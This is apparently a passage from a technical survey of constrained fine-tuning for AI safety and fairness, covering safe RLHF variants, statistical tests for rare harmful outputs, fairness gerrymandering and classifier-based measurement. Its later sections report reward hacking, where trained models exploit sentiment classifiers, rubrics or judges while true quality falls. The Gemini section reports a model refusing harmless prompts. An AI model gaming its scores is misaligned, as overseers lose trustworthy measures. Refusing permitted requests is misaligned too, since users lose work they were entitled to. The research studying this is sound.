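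Roy and colleagues first tried fixed penalties in their Arena environment, where a character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and having energy left 99% of the time. They tested seven penalty sizes for each fault. With only the marker constraint, every size satisfied it and many also performed well. When they added the lava constraint, only two of the 49 combinations satisfied both constraints and performed well. With all three constraints, none of the 343 combinations did.

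Multipliers that change during training removed the need for this search. The character learned to reach the goal under each of five constraints separately, but with all five at once it satisfied the constraints and failed completely to reach the goal.

One cause was a step that Roy and colleagues added to keep training stable. If a constraint takes a long time to satisfy, its multiplier can grow until training collapses. To prevent this, they rescaled the multipliers so that their sum plus the weight on the main task equalled one. When the character broke several constraints at once, little weight remained for the task. Once it found behaviour that satisfied them all, it could hardly improve at the task without breaking some of them again.

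The solution was to add success as a constraint, requiring the character to reach the goal in 99% of episodes. As long as the character fell short of that rate, the multiplier for success also increased the weight on the ordinary reward for approaching the goal. The character then learned to satisfy all the constraints and reach the goal. The method also worked with four behavioural constraints on a much larger map with buildings and uneven ground, although training took up to 50 million steps instead of 10 million.

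A failure rate does not measure severity, so a mildly rude answer and instructions for a nerve agent count equally. Hounie and colleagues raise this objection to limits on the probability of failure, which allow violations of any size as long as they are rare. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) applies such limits, called chance constraints, to fine-tuning language models.

Hounie and colleagues instead give each training example its own multiplier and its own allowance u for exceeding the limit. They add β times the average of u² to the training loss, so exceeding the limit by 2 on one example adds as much to the loss as exceeding it by 1 on four. The developer can raise β to enforce the limit more strictly. In tests on small language models, the method reduced the largest violations and mostly preserved performance.

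### Stronger guarantees about the average

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty,

λ · max(E[C(x, y)] − d, 0),

where d is now the limit on the average cost. They take the average first and remove negative values afterwards, whereas RePO removes negative values from each response's cost before averaging. The ten responses therefore receive no penalty. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their constraint applies only to the average, and argue that enforcing it on every response would make training brittle.

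If rewards lie between 0 and R and λ is at least R/ε, the fixed penalty guarantees that the best solution exceeds the limit by at most ε, because no gain in reward could make up for the penalty for a larger violation. With rewards of up to 10 and ε = 0.01, λ would have to be at least 1,000. The researchers instead choose a moderate λ by experiment, so the guarantee may be much weaker for the models they train.

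They also use a cost model that gives scores between 0 and 1, which limits how much safe responses can compensate for unsafe ones. If the average score is at most 0.05, no more than 10% of responses can score 0.5 or higher. In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, their model's response was less harmful than Safe RLHF's 677 times and more harmful 455 times. It was more helpful 602 times and less helpful 503 times. On 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests, the new cost model rated 14 of their model's responses unsafe, compared with 98 of Safe RLHF's. Since the researchers changed both the penalty and the cost model, these results do not show how much the penalty contributed.

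Another possible problem is that a measured average may be below the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, set aside some prompts for a final safety test. From the costs of the model's responses to these prompts, their method, HC-RLHF, calculates

upper limit = sample average + t · s/√m,

where m is the number of responses, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t depends on the required confidence. If the upper limit is above the threshold, the method returns no model. Training uses a stricter constraint of the same form, to make a pass more likely. This constraint also penalises variation in costs, which may indirectly discourage extreme responses.

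At 90% confidence, the ten responses give an upper limit of +0.43 for the average, so the model fails. With 4,000 responses in the same proportions, the upper limit is −0.36 and it passes. The extra data make it more certain that the average is below zero, but one response in ten is still harmful.

In a test with Llama3.2-3B, HC-RLHF met all five thresholds, from 0 to −12, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. The researchers ran this test only once. On 100 other prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's response less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46 cases and more harmful in 29.

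### Constraining the worst responses

The average cost can also fall while the worst costs rise. Suppose a model starts with nine responses that each cost 0 and one that costs 2, and training changes these costs to −1 and 5. The average falls from 0.2 to −0.4, but the highest cost more than doubles.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, therefore compare whole cost distributions. They aim for a condition called first-order stochastic dominance: if each model's responses are sorted from lowest to highest cost, the new model's cost is no higher than the starting model's at any position. The example fails this condition because the cost at the last position rises.

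The RAD training method uses a weaker condition. It averages the improvements across all positions, counting any deterioration as zero, and requires the average to be at least κ. In the example, nine positions improve by 1 and the last counts as zero, so the average is 0.9. The new model would satisfy the condition for κ = 0.5 even though its tail is worse. The guarantee of lower risk holds in full only if no position gets worse, though the researchers report that deteriorations typically shrink towards zero by the end of training.

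A developer can close this gap by putting more weight on the responses with the highest costs. With all the weight on the worst tenth, the example's result is zero, so it fails. Weighting the responses this way constrains the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost of the worst responses, up to a chosen share of the total. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related approach that maximises the average reward of the worst responses to each prompt.

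Chittepu and colleagues tested seven weightings on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. The cost model rated 55% of Qwen's responses safe before Safe RLHF and 93% after it. RAD reached 92% with equal weights and 97% with CVaR. The CVaR model gave more safe responses than the Safe RLHF model but had a higher average cost, so choosing by average cost would have favoured the model with more unsafe responses.

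The reward model scored the CVaR model's answers as less helpful than Safe RLHF's. Three weightings that rise more gradually towards the high-cost end reached about 96% with similar helpfulness. The advantage was less clear on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR model less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.6% of these prompts and more harmful on 24.9%. These figures varied by about seven percentage points between training runs.

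### How many samples does a rare failure need?

Developers have to estimate all of these quantities from samples. Suppose a model gives a harmful response with probability p. The chance that n independent responses are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 responses without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 0.1%. At that rate, a service that answers a million requests a day would give about 1,000 harmful responses a day. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 responses without a failure. To show that it is below one in a million, they need about three million.

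A good model may still fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 0.05%, half the limit of 0.1%, it has only a 22% chance of producing 3,000 responses without a failure. A longer test can allow a few failures and still give a model at the limit less than a 5% chance of passing. The same model with a 0.05% failure rate passes 44% of the time with 10,000 responses and up to four failures allowed, and 79% of the time with 20,000 responses and up to 12 failures allowed.

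The same calculation applies to tests of a training method. Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times with an allowed failure rate of 10%, and it never returned a model whose average cost was above the limit. If the runs were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%, so 30 runs are barely enough to support the 10% guarantee. However, the runs were not fully independent because they used resampled training data.

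A test of the average can also miss rare but severe harm. Suppose 9,999 responses in 10,000 have a cost of −0.05 and one has a cost of 1,000. The true average is about +0.05, above a limit of zero. But 74% of tests with 3,000 responses would include no severe case. Every measured cost would then be −0.05, the standard deviation would be zero, and the model would pass HC-RLHF's test. The test's formula assumes that sample averages follow a bell curve, which is badly wrong here.

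Chittepu and colleagues also offer a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only a known minimum and maximum cost. With a cost range of 1,000 and 3,000 test responses, this version adds a margin of about 20 to the average cost at 90% confidence, so this model would correctly fail. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about 460 million responses.

Training has the same difficulty with rare failures, as the experiments with rare clusters showed.

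These calculations also assume that the test prompts resemble the prompts that users will send. Someone who wants a harmful response will look for prompts that produce one. Suppose a model's failures all come from one type of prompt that makes up 0.1% of the test. Its overall failure rate on the test can't exceed 0.1%, but a user who sends only that type of prompt could get a harmful response every time.

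## What happens when a target holds overall but not in each context?

An average over all prompts can hide a stereotype, just as it can hide a harmful response. The table compares the earlier model, which makes every lawyer a man and every nurse a woman, with two others. The two prompts are again equally common.

| Model | Women among lawyers | Women among nurses | Women overall |
|---|---|---|---|
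| Complete stereotype | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Partial stereotype | 18% | 82% | 50% |
| Balanced for each prompt | 50% | 50% | 50% |

All three models meet an overall target of 50% women, but whether the first two meet it depends on what users request. If lawyers came up in 80% of prompts, the share of women would fall to 20% in the first model and 31% in the second, but stay at 50% in the third.

Choosing the feasible model closest to the base model, on average over the prompts, does not remove the stereotype. A single overall target has one coefficient α for all prompts. For a yes/no feature, the exponential tilt multiplies the odds of a woman (the probability of a woman divided by the probability of a man) by e^α on both prompts, so the ratio between the nurses' odds and the lawyers' odds doesn't change.

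Suppose 10% of the base model's lawyers and 70% of its nurses are women, for 40% overall. Multiplying the odds of being a woman by 1.96 in both professions raises the overall share to 50% and gives the second model in the table. This correction moves nurses further from 50%, and a nurse's odds of being a woman are still 21 times a lawyer's.

Giving each prompt its own constraint, with its own coefficient, multiplies the odds by 9 for lawyers and by 3/7 for nurses, which produces the third model. This could not repair the first model, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero. The developer also now needs a list of contexts and a target for each. Smith and colleagues used such a list for their children's stories, and of the six professions not on the list, two became less balanced.

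### Stereotypes that cancel out

This kind of cancellation occurs in real models. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (Plitsis, Bouritsas et al., 2025) tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used open image model, on an existing list of occupation prompts. Men made up 53% of the people in the images. According to the paper, the individual prompts gave biased results, but the list included both occupations stereotyped as male and occupations stereotyped as female.

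Another list of prompts can give a very different average. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, generated 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion, including version 1.5. On average, the share of women in the images was 20 to 46 percentage points lower than in the American workforce. Women are 48% of American scientists, but 82–99% of the generated scientists were men. The two studies also used different programs to classify the images, so the prompts may not explain the whole difference.

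Language models can overrepresent women and still follow stereotypes. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025) asked ten models for 75 stories about each of 106 occupations. Women typically made up between 65% and just over 80% of the main characters. They made up at least 80% in 35 occupations, while men did so in five.

The researchers then ranked the occupations by their share of men and compared the order with people's ratings of how male each job seems. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau ranged from 0.46 to 0.74, so between 73% and 87% of pairs of occupations were in the same order. For every model, the order matched people's ratings more closely than it matched employment statistics.

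Multiplying the odds that the main character is a woman by the same factor in every occupation would produce this pattern, because it raises women's share in each occupation without changing how the occupations rank. Chen and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful and harmless caused the shift, since men were the main characters in 82% of stories by the older GPT-2 XL, which had no such training. But GPT-2 XL differs from the newer models in many other ways, and the comparison doesn't show that any developer set an overall target.

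### Satisfying parity and defeating its purpose

In research on lending, hiring and advertising, statistical parity means that every group receives each decision at the same rate. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) accept that this can be valuable. Under exact parity, for example, learning what decision someone received reveals nothing about that person's group. But their paper, *Fairness Through Awareness*, also describes several ways in which parity can hold while individuals are treated plainly unfairly.

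An organisation can meet an overall target and still choose badly within one group, even without bad intent. Suppose the most talented students in one group tend to study engineering, while those in another tend to study finance. An organisation that recruits only finance students may take equal shares of both groups and still miss the most talented people in the first, because it ignores group membership.

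Another case is deliberate. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and 20 in each group are qualified. A firm interviews ten qualified people from the first group and ten unqualified people from the second. It has interviewed 10% of each group, but it can use the second group's poor results to justify rejecting its members in future. Dwork and colleagues report hearing of a milder version, in which firms facing hiring audits interview enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the best ones.

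Parity for a group also doesn't guarantee parity for people within it. Suppose an advertiser has to show an advertisement to HIV-positive people at the same 10% rate as everyone else, but wants to reach people with AIDS. Of 1,000 HIV-positive people, 200 have AIDS. The advertiser can meet the 10% rate by showing the advertisement to half of the people with AIDS and none of the other 800.

Dwork and colleagues propose that a decision-maker should treat similar individuals similarly:

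D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

Here M(x) gives the probability of each decision for person x, D measures the difference between two sets of probabilities, and d(x, y) measures how much two people differ in ways that matter for the task. If all qualified applicants are at distance 0 from one another, the firm must give them the same chance of an interview. It could give each of the 40 a 50% chance, which on average produces ten interviews in each group.

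This rule leads to parity only if the groups are alike. When D is the total variation distance and no two people are more than 1 apart, the largest gap in rates that the rule allows is the Wasserstein distance between the groups. Suppose only ten people in the second group were qualified, and the distance between a qualified and an unqualified applicant was 1. The groups would then be 0.1 apart, so their rates could differ by up to ten percentage points. Interviewing everyone qualified would produce that gap, 20% against 10%. Dwork and colleagues describe a version for cases where society wants parity anyway, which enforces parity between groups while treating similar people within each group similarly.

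This rule protects individuals, but it also brings back judgements about individuals because it depends on d, the measure of how similar two applicants are. Two hundred applicants form 19,900 pairs, and somebody has to decide how similar each pair is or find a formula to calculate it. Dwork and colleagues call justifying this measure one of the most challenging parts of their approach, and ask how few pairs an expert panel would need to judge.

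### Fair to each group, unfair to the combinations

A less demanding approach is to keep using group rates but check many more groups. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) shows why this is necessary with the example of a classifier that accepts only Black men and white women.

| Accepted | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
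| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If the four combinations are equally common, the classifier satisfies parity by race and by sex, although it treats the combinations as unequally as possible. The three-bit example shows the same pattern. Kearns and colleagues call it fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

They measure unfairness to a group as

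(group's share of the population) × (gap between the group's rate and the overall rate),

and require it to be at most γ for every group in a large collection. In the example, the unfairness is zero for men, women, Black people and white people, but 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 for Black women.

With d protected attributes, a collection can easily contain 2^d groups. The data needed to estimate this measure for all of them grows only in proportion to d, so 20 attributes need about twice as much data as ten. Finding the worst-treated group among a million or more is harder than getting enough data.

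Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, which here means finding a rule that predicts the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes better than chance, whenever the collection contains a rule that does so by a clear margin. Each rule picks out a group, and knowing who belongs to that group helps to predict the decisions exactly when the classifier treats the group differently. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm solves this problem for all data, even when each group is a simple combination such as "Black and female and foreign-born".

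Ordinary learning methods often work on problems that are hard in the worst case, so Kearns and colleagues used them to build a practical algorithm. It alternates between a program called the Auditor, which searches for the group with the largest violation, and one called the Learner, which trains a classifier with penalties for the violations found so far. The result is a random mixture of the classifiers from all rounds.

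They tested it on 1,994 American communities, using 122 features to predict which had the highest rates of violent crime. The Auditor searched for groups defined by weighted sums of 18 attributes related to race, such as the percentage of Hispanic residents. They measured unfairness by false positives, which were lower-crime communities that the classifier labelled high-crime.

| Classifier | Error | Unfairness |
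|---|---|---|
| Always predict lower crime | about 30% | 0 |
| Strictest setting | about 21% | 0 |
| Loosest setting reported | about 12% | 0.025 |

An unfairness of 0.025 could mean that lower-crime communities in one group make up a quarter of the data and have a false positive rate ten percentage points from the average. Reducing the measured unfairness to zero removed about half of the classifier's advantage over the constant prediction. An unfairness of zero means only that the Auditor found no violation, and its regression method could have missed one. Kearns and colleagues also measured the results on the same communities they used for training.

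Gerrymandering can happen unintentionally. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), common fairness methods in follow-up experiments often satisfied constraints on single attributes while treating groups defined by combinations of attributes very unequally.

Image models have a related problem, in which balancing one attribute can unbalance another. *Mitigate One, Skew Another?* (Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 occupation prompts, correcting eight attributes one at a time, including gender, age, ethnicity and clothing. In over 29% of cases, the correction worsened the balance of other attributes. In one example, making athletes more ethnically diverse would reduce the share of women, because the model drew South Asian athletes mostly as men.

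Shukla and colleagues' method lets a user set a target and a priority for each attribute, then repeatedly corrects the attribute whose correction should help most overall. It scored 0.33 on a scale from 0 (unbiased) to 1 (completely biased), compared with 0.52 for an existing method. The score measures bias in each attribute separately and averages the results, so a low value does not show that combinations of attributes are balanced.

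### Gemini's images of people

Some contexts call for no variety. In February 2024, Google added a feature for generating images of people to its Gemini app. It paused the feature within three weeks, after users received images such as female popes and racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War.

In the blog post *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) explained the failure. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, which users may want when they ask for football players or a person walking a dog. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as requests for "a Black teacher in a classroom" or for people in a particular historical setting, where users should get what they asked for. Separately, the model became more cautious than Google intended and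 refused some harmless prompts.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a note that the responses were "completely unacceptable" and promised changes, including better evaluations before launch (NPR report carried by Michigan Public, 2024). The episode shows that an aim suited to many prompts can produce absurd results when a system applies it to others. It is not evidence about the constrained training methods described earlier, because Raghavan's post doesn't describe how the tuning worked or mention any numerical target.

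*Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch et al., 2025) introduces DivBench, a test for this problem. It has 20 prompts that should produce a range of people, such as "farmer", 20 that imply a gender, such as "pope", and 20 that imply a race, such as "samurai". Precision falls when a model draws people who don't fit the prompt, such as female popes, and recall falls when it leaves out people who do, such as female farmers.

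Most of the models tested had high precision but poor recall. Adobe's Firefly had the best recall but lower precision. Steering each Stable Diffusion 3.5 image towards a randomly chosen gender and race, whatever the prompt, was meant to make the model more diverse. It improved recall but also changed the images for prompts such as "pope".

One method first asked a language model which genders and races suited the prompt, then added a matching description to the prompt. It had the best precision and recall of the methods compared. In effect, the language model sets a separate target for each context. But the test was small, and another AI model judged the images.

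Correcting a model's defaults can also affect how it responds to explicit requests. *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (2026) reports that a corrected image model may show equal numbers of male and female doctors but often struggle to draw a male doctor when a user asks for one. A developer who tested only the prompt "a photo of a doctor" would miss this problem.

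*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in many tests of language models. Of the 37 earlier fairness benchmarks it reviewed, 32 rewarded models for treating all groups alike, but the correct answer to some questions depends on the group. For example, American law on compulsory military service applies to men and not women, and a synagogue may in some cases restrict a senior post to Jewish applicants. Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 questions, half of which require a model to distinguish between groups and half of which require it to treat them alike. They found that existing ways of reducing bias can make models worse at distinguishing between groups when they should.

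A model may be able to recognise these differences without using them. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests that models fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler than working out which differences matter and what follows from them. Asking for these two steps separately improved answers significantly across ten models and four benchmarks.

### How many contexts can a developer cover?

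The obvious remedy is to list more contexts and set a suitable target for each. Plitsis and colleagues show what can happen outside such a list, using two corrected versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5. One was trained to match target shares of gender and race, using the method from *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (2023). The other uses DiffLens, which adjusts the model while it generates each image. The table gives the share of men in the images.

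| Prompts | Original | Fine-tuned | DiffLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing occupation list | 53% | 49% | 31% |
| Written by a language model | 69% | 59% | 44% |
| Written to favour men subtly | 85% | 73% | 46% |
| Found by searching for male bias | 91% | 76% | 67% |

For the last row, a language model wrote prompts one token at a time. At each step, the search kept the candidates that scored highest on

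ln P(s) + λ ln(average predicted probability of a man),

where P(s) is the language model's probability for the prompt s. The first term keeps the prompt natural, and the second favours prompts that produce men. The researchers discarded prompts that mentioned or clearly implied a gender.

Small details in the prompt had large effects on the gender ratio. In the original model, 58% of artists were men, but this rose to 79% when the prompt described the artist as "focusing intently". When it described the artist as "ethereally beautiful", 84% were women.

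The 59% for prompts from a language model is probably a better guide to what an ordinary user of the fine-tuned model will see than the 76%, which comes from a search for the worst cases. Even the 59% may be skewed, because the language model's prompts may over-represent male-dominated occupations. The remaining bias seems to be mainly towards men, since even a search for prompts that favour women led the fine-tuned model to produce images with only 42% women.

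The results for race don't depend on the search. The fine-tuned model was trained with four racial categories, so balance means about 25% each. On the occupation list, 28% of people were white and 23% were Black, but on prompts written by a language model, 48% were white and 13% were Black.

Some corrections carry over to new prompts. The method in *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) learns only from the prompt "a photo of a person", yet it also reduced gender imbalance for particular occupations. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) reports that correcting gender and race together also made images of unfamiliar professions, such as carpentry, more diverse. A developer may therefore not need to list every occupation. Small changes in wording are harder to cover because there are so many of them.

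Measuring each context separately soon requires a very large number of outputs. Estimating one share to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 385 outputs. Combining 100 occupations with ten places and ten moods gives 10,000 contexts, which would need almost four million outputs. Plitsis and colleagues' tests used ten images per prompt, which gives a margin of error of about 31 percentage points for a single prompt, although the average over 100 prompts is much more precise.

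The problem is larger for combinations of attributes. Shukla and colleagues' eight attributes would have 256 combinations even if each had only two values. They generated 48 images per prompt, so at least 208 of those combinations would be missing from the images for any one prompt.

Kearns and colleagues avoid needing so much data by giving small groups little weight. Their measure multiplies each gap by the group's share of the population, so with γ = 0.01, any group that makes up less than 1% of the population passes automatically. If attributes are independent and each divides the population in half, every group defined by seven attributes falls below 1%. A classifier could reject everyone in such a group and still meet the constraint.

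Searching for failures can replace checking every context. Plitsis and colleagues suggest adding the prompts they find to the training data of correction methods, much as the Learner responds to each group the Auditor finds. This directs effort to the contexts where the model does worst, but it protects only against failures that the search can find.

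## Does the supervision disappear, or move into the classifier that does the counting?

A program has to classify every image in a set before it can find that 91% of the people shown are men. Training to meet an aggregate constraint also requires computing the feature h(x) for each output. When Smith and colleagues balanced the animals in TarFlow's images, they trained for 50 steps with 256 images in each, and an OpenAI model, GPT o5-mini, labelled all 12,800 images individually. No person had to label them, but how much human labelling such a count relies on depends on the program that does the counting.

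### From word searches to classifiers of harm

The table lists features from experiments described earlier, starting with those that need the least human judgement.

| Feature | How a program measures it | What people had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The text contains "amazing" | Searches for the word | Only which word to look for |
| Share of a protein in helices and strands | Calculates it from the positions of atoms | How to define a helix and a strand |
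| The biography is about a woman | Calculates the share of pronouns that are female | Which pronouns to count, and the cutoff |
| The biography is about a scientist | Looks for words on a list | Which occupations belong on the list |
| The lawyer in a story is a woman | Checks pronouns, titles and first names | Which first names are usually female |
| The text is very positive | Runs a trained sentiment classifier | The sentiment of individual texts |
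| The response is harmful | Runs a trained cost model | The harm in individual responses |

For the first five features, people state a rule once and a program applies it to any number of outputs. The rule can still differ from what its author intended. Khalifa and colleagues included "philosopher", "historian" and "student" in their list of science words. More than half of the sample biographies they printed from the "scientists only" experiment describe philosophers, and all of these satisfy the rule. Their pronoun rule also counted one biography as a man's because it used "he", although the biography had introduced its subject as an actress.

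Smith and colleagues' rule for the children's stories first checks whether the second sentence begins with "he" or "she". If it doesn't, the rule searches the first sentence for a title such as "Mrs." or a first name listed in a database. One of their published stories never uses a pronoun for its main character, a teacher called Ray, so the label depends entirely on the name. They acknowledge that the method is crude but consider it good enough for a proof of concept.

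The last two features depend on per-example supervision. It is less clear whether GPT o5-mini does. Smith and colleagues did not need their own labelled animals because they could rely on whatever human-made material OpenAI had used to train the model.

### Judgements in the base model and the tests

The base model also reflects human choices. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 700,000 Wikipedia biographies, so the tilted model inherits volunteers' decisions about who deserved an article and what it should mention.

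*Position* (Lao, 2026) makes a similar argument about computer vision. Models trained on unlabelled photographs still learn from pictures that somebody chose to take and publish. In ordinary image searches, for example, tigers are usually in the centre and cup handles often point to the right. Lao read all 287 papers with "unsupervised" in the title at a leading vision conference between 2020 and 2025, and found that they increasingly relied on models somebody else had already trained. Geometry and motion, rather than human preferences, provide some of the information in unlabelled data, as gravity did in the pillow experiment.

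Researchers often still use labels to check their results or, as in the blood cell experiment, to choose which version of a classifier to keep. In the animal experiment, GPT o5-mini labelled the images during training and also supplied the final proportions, so any consistent mistake it made would affect both. Smith and colleagues marked some of the model's labels as wrong in their published sample of images.

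### A classifier that is right 95% of the time

Suppose a classifier flags 90% of the biographies that are about women and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It flags 7.4% of the base model's output. If the true share of women is s, then

0.9s + 0.05(1 − s) = 0.074,

which gives s = 2.8%. Men's biographies are so much more common that the 5% of them flagged by mistake outnumber the women's biographies. Only 34% of the flagged texts are about women, although the classifier labels 95% of all texts correctly.

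The developer now tilts the model until the classifier flags 50% of its texts. This multiplies the probability of every flagged text by 6.76 and that of every other text by 0.54, whether or not the classifier is correct.

| Biographies per 10,000 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| About a woman, flagged | 254 | 1,717 |
| About a woman, not flagged | 28 | 15 |
| About a man, flagged | 486 | 3,283 |
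| About a man, not flagged | 9,232 | 4,985 |

By the classifier's count, the model meets its target, but only 17% of the biographies are about women. Most of the additional flagged texts are men's biographies that resemble women's, perhaps because they include a lot about a wife or mother.

### Why the usual correction gives 53%

Medical researchers have long had to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to language models that grade other models' answers:

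true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the classifier flags (here 90%), and specificity is the share of other cases that it leaves unflagged (here 95%). For the original model, the formula correctly converts the flagged share of 7.4% into a true share of 2.8%. For the tilted model, where the classifier flags 50%, the formula gives (0.50 + 0.95 − 1)/0.85, or 53%, which is about three times the true share.

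The formula fails because the tilt has changed the error rates. The classifier now flags 3,283 of the 8,268 biographies of men, so its false positive rate has risen from 5% to 40%, while its sensitivity has risen from 90% to 99%. The classifier is the same, but the model now writes far more of the texts that the classifier gets wrong.

If the developer had instead raised the share of women by adding ordinary biographies of women, the classifier's error rates would not have changed, and the true share would be 53%. The same reported 50% can therefore correspond to very different true shares, depending on how the model reached it.

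Lee and colleagues list the assumptions behind several ways of estimating a true share. The table applies each one to the tilted model, using hand-labelled outputs from the base model as the audit sample.

| Method | What must be the same in both models | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Use the audit sample's share | The true share | 2.8% |
| Add the audit's average error to the report | The average gap between human and classifier labels | 45% |
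| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 53% |
| Conditional calibration | The share of women among flagged texts, and among unflagged ones | 17% |

Conditional calibration is the right method here because an exact tilt changes only how often the model writes flagged texts, not what they contain. Lee and colleagues recommend the Rogan–Gladen formula for a different situation, where the proportion of correct answers changes but the judge's error rates don't. In their simulations of that situation, it was the only method in their table that remained unbiased.

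### When training exploits the classifier

A trained network is rarely an exact tilt, so even 17% could be too optimistic. If training pushed the model towards texts the classifier flags by mistake, the share of women among flagged texts might fall from 34% to 20%. Only 10% of the model's biographies would then be about women, though the classifier would still flag 50%.

Most experiments on this problem use rewards for individual outputs, not constraints on averages. When Khalifa and colleagues rewarded a model for very positive text without a KL penalty, it wrote phrases such as "High quality performance high quality performance product", and the sentiment classifier classified them as very positive.

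Recent experiments compare the score used in training with a more trusted measure. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model trained on medical questions using scores from a rubric, or checklist. On a separate set of health questions, the rubric score and the trusted score rose together for about 240 training steps. The trusted score peaked at 31.2% and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the rubric score kept rising to 72%. In a similar experiment with science questions, the trusted score fell 22 points from its peak.

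The damage was greater in *Better Call Reward* (2026), which tested a legal reasoning model on 320 questions before and after training. The model lost 141 correct answers and gained only four. Its answers also became 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon. The reward barely correlated with accuracy during training, so it was a poor measure from the start.

The training method matters as well as the measure. In *GRPO-Guard* (2025), image models trained to draw legible text began to neglect the rest of the scene, and their trusted scores fell sharply. A modified method reached similar scores on the training measure while keeping the trusted scores high. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the gap between the two kinds of score grows predictably as optimisation becomes stronger.

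A judge that does well on existing texts is not necessarily the best one to train against. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tested language models as judges of creative writing. Judges saved partway through their own training sometimes produced better writers than later versions did. An audit of a classifier on the base model's outputs could likewise fail to show how well the classifier works in training.

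The closest comparison for averages is the animal experiment, where image quality got worse as the reported proportions improved. GPT o5-mini had to give each image exactly one label, so a blend of a lion and a wolf could count as a wolf. The reward experiments provide stronger evidence, because nobody measured how the labeller's accuracy changed during training in the animal experiment.

Training towards an average may lead to less exploitation than training on a reward. Once the reported share reaches a target of 50%, training gains nothing by raising it further, whereas a reward can often keep rising. This protection is weak when the feature is rare at first, because the model has to change a lot to reach the target, and it disappears when the target is 100%.

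Averages are more vulnerable than rankings to a constant error in the classifier. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same amount to every output's score leaves the ranking correct, so the error does no harm when choosing the highest-scoring outputs. But if a developer requires an average sentiment score of 0.6 and the classifier scores every output 0.1 too high, the true average will be 0.5.

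### What a small labelled sample can do

Moving the judgement into a classifier can still save a lot of work. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), researchers used a language model to decide whether review comments on scientific papers were similar. They checked it on 164 labelled pairs, found a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 97%, and used these rates to correct counts across 65,704 pairs. None of the labelled pairs consisted of two human comments, and the paper calls it plausible but untested that the same error rates apply to such pairs.

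Correction can also help with generative models that nobody has trained against the classifier. In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) had people label about 9,000 faces from each of two image generators. For one generator, the estimate of one sex's share from a gender classifier with about 97% accuracy was off by 4.98% of the true value. Correcting for the classifier's error rates reduced the error to 0.62%. Some earlier papers had reported fairness improvements of less than 3%, smaller than the uncorrected error. The correction assumes that the classifier's error rates on its validation images also apply to the generated ones.

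That assumption can fail even when the two models have no connection to the classifier. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. When Fiedler used one set of error rates for both models, the corrected results put Gemma 33 points behind with one judge and 22 points behind with another. The uncorrected results were closer to the truth but still put Gemma 13 and 12 points behind.

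Fiedler traces this to judges that were much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so when that number is small, a small mistake in the error rates becomes a large mistake in the result. With separate labelled samples for each model and a method that relies less on a weak judge, Fiedler got the direction right but put Gemma's lead at 13 to 15 points. Comparing a model before and after calibration calls for the same caution as comparing two different models.

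When a classifier misses most true cases, it may be impossible to correct the rate it reports. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an automatic judge of customer transactions that found only about 20% of the defects. As a rough illustration, the paper estimates that a reported defect rate of 10% could mean a true rate of 29% to 56%. A reported rate of zero puts no useful limit on the true rate.

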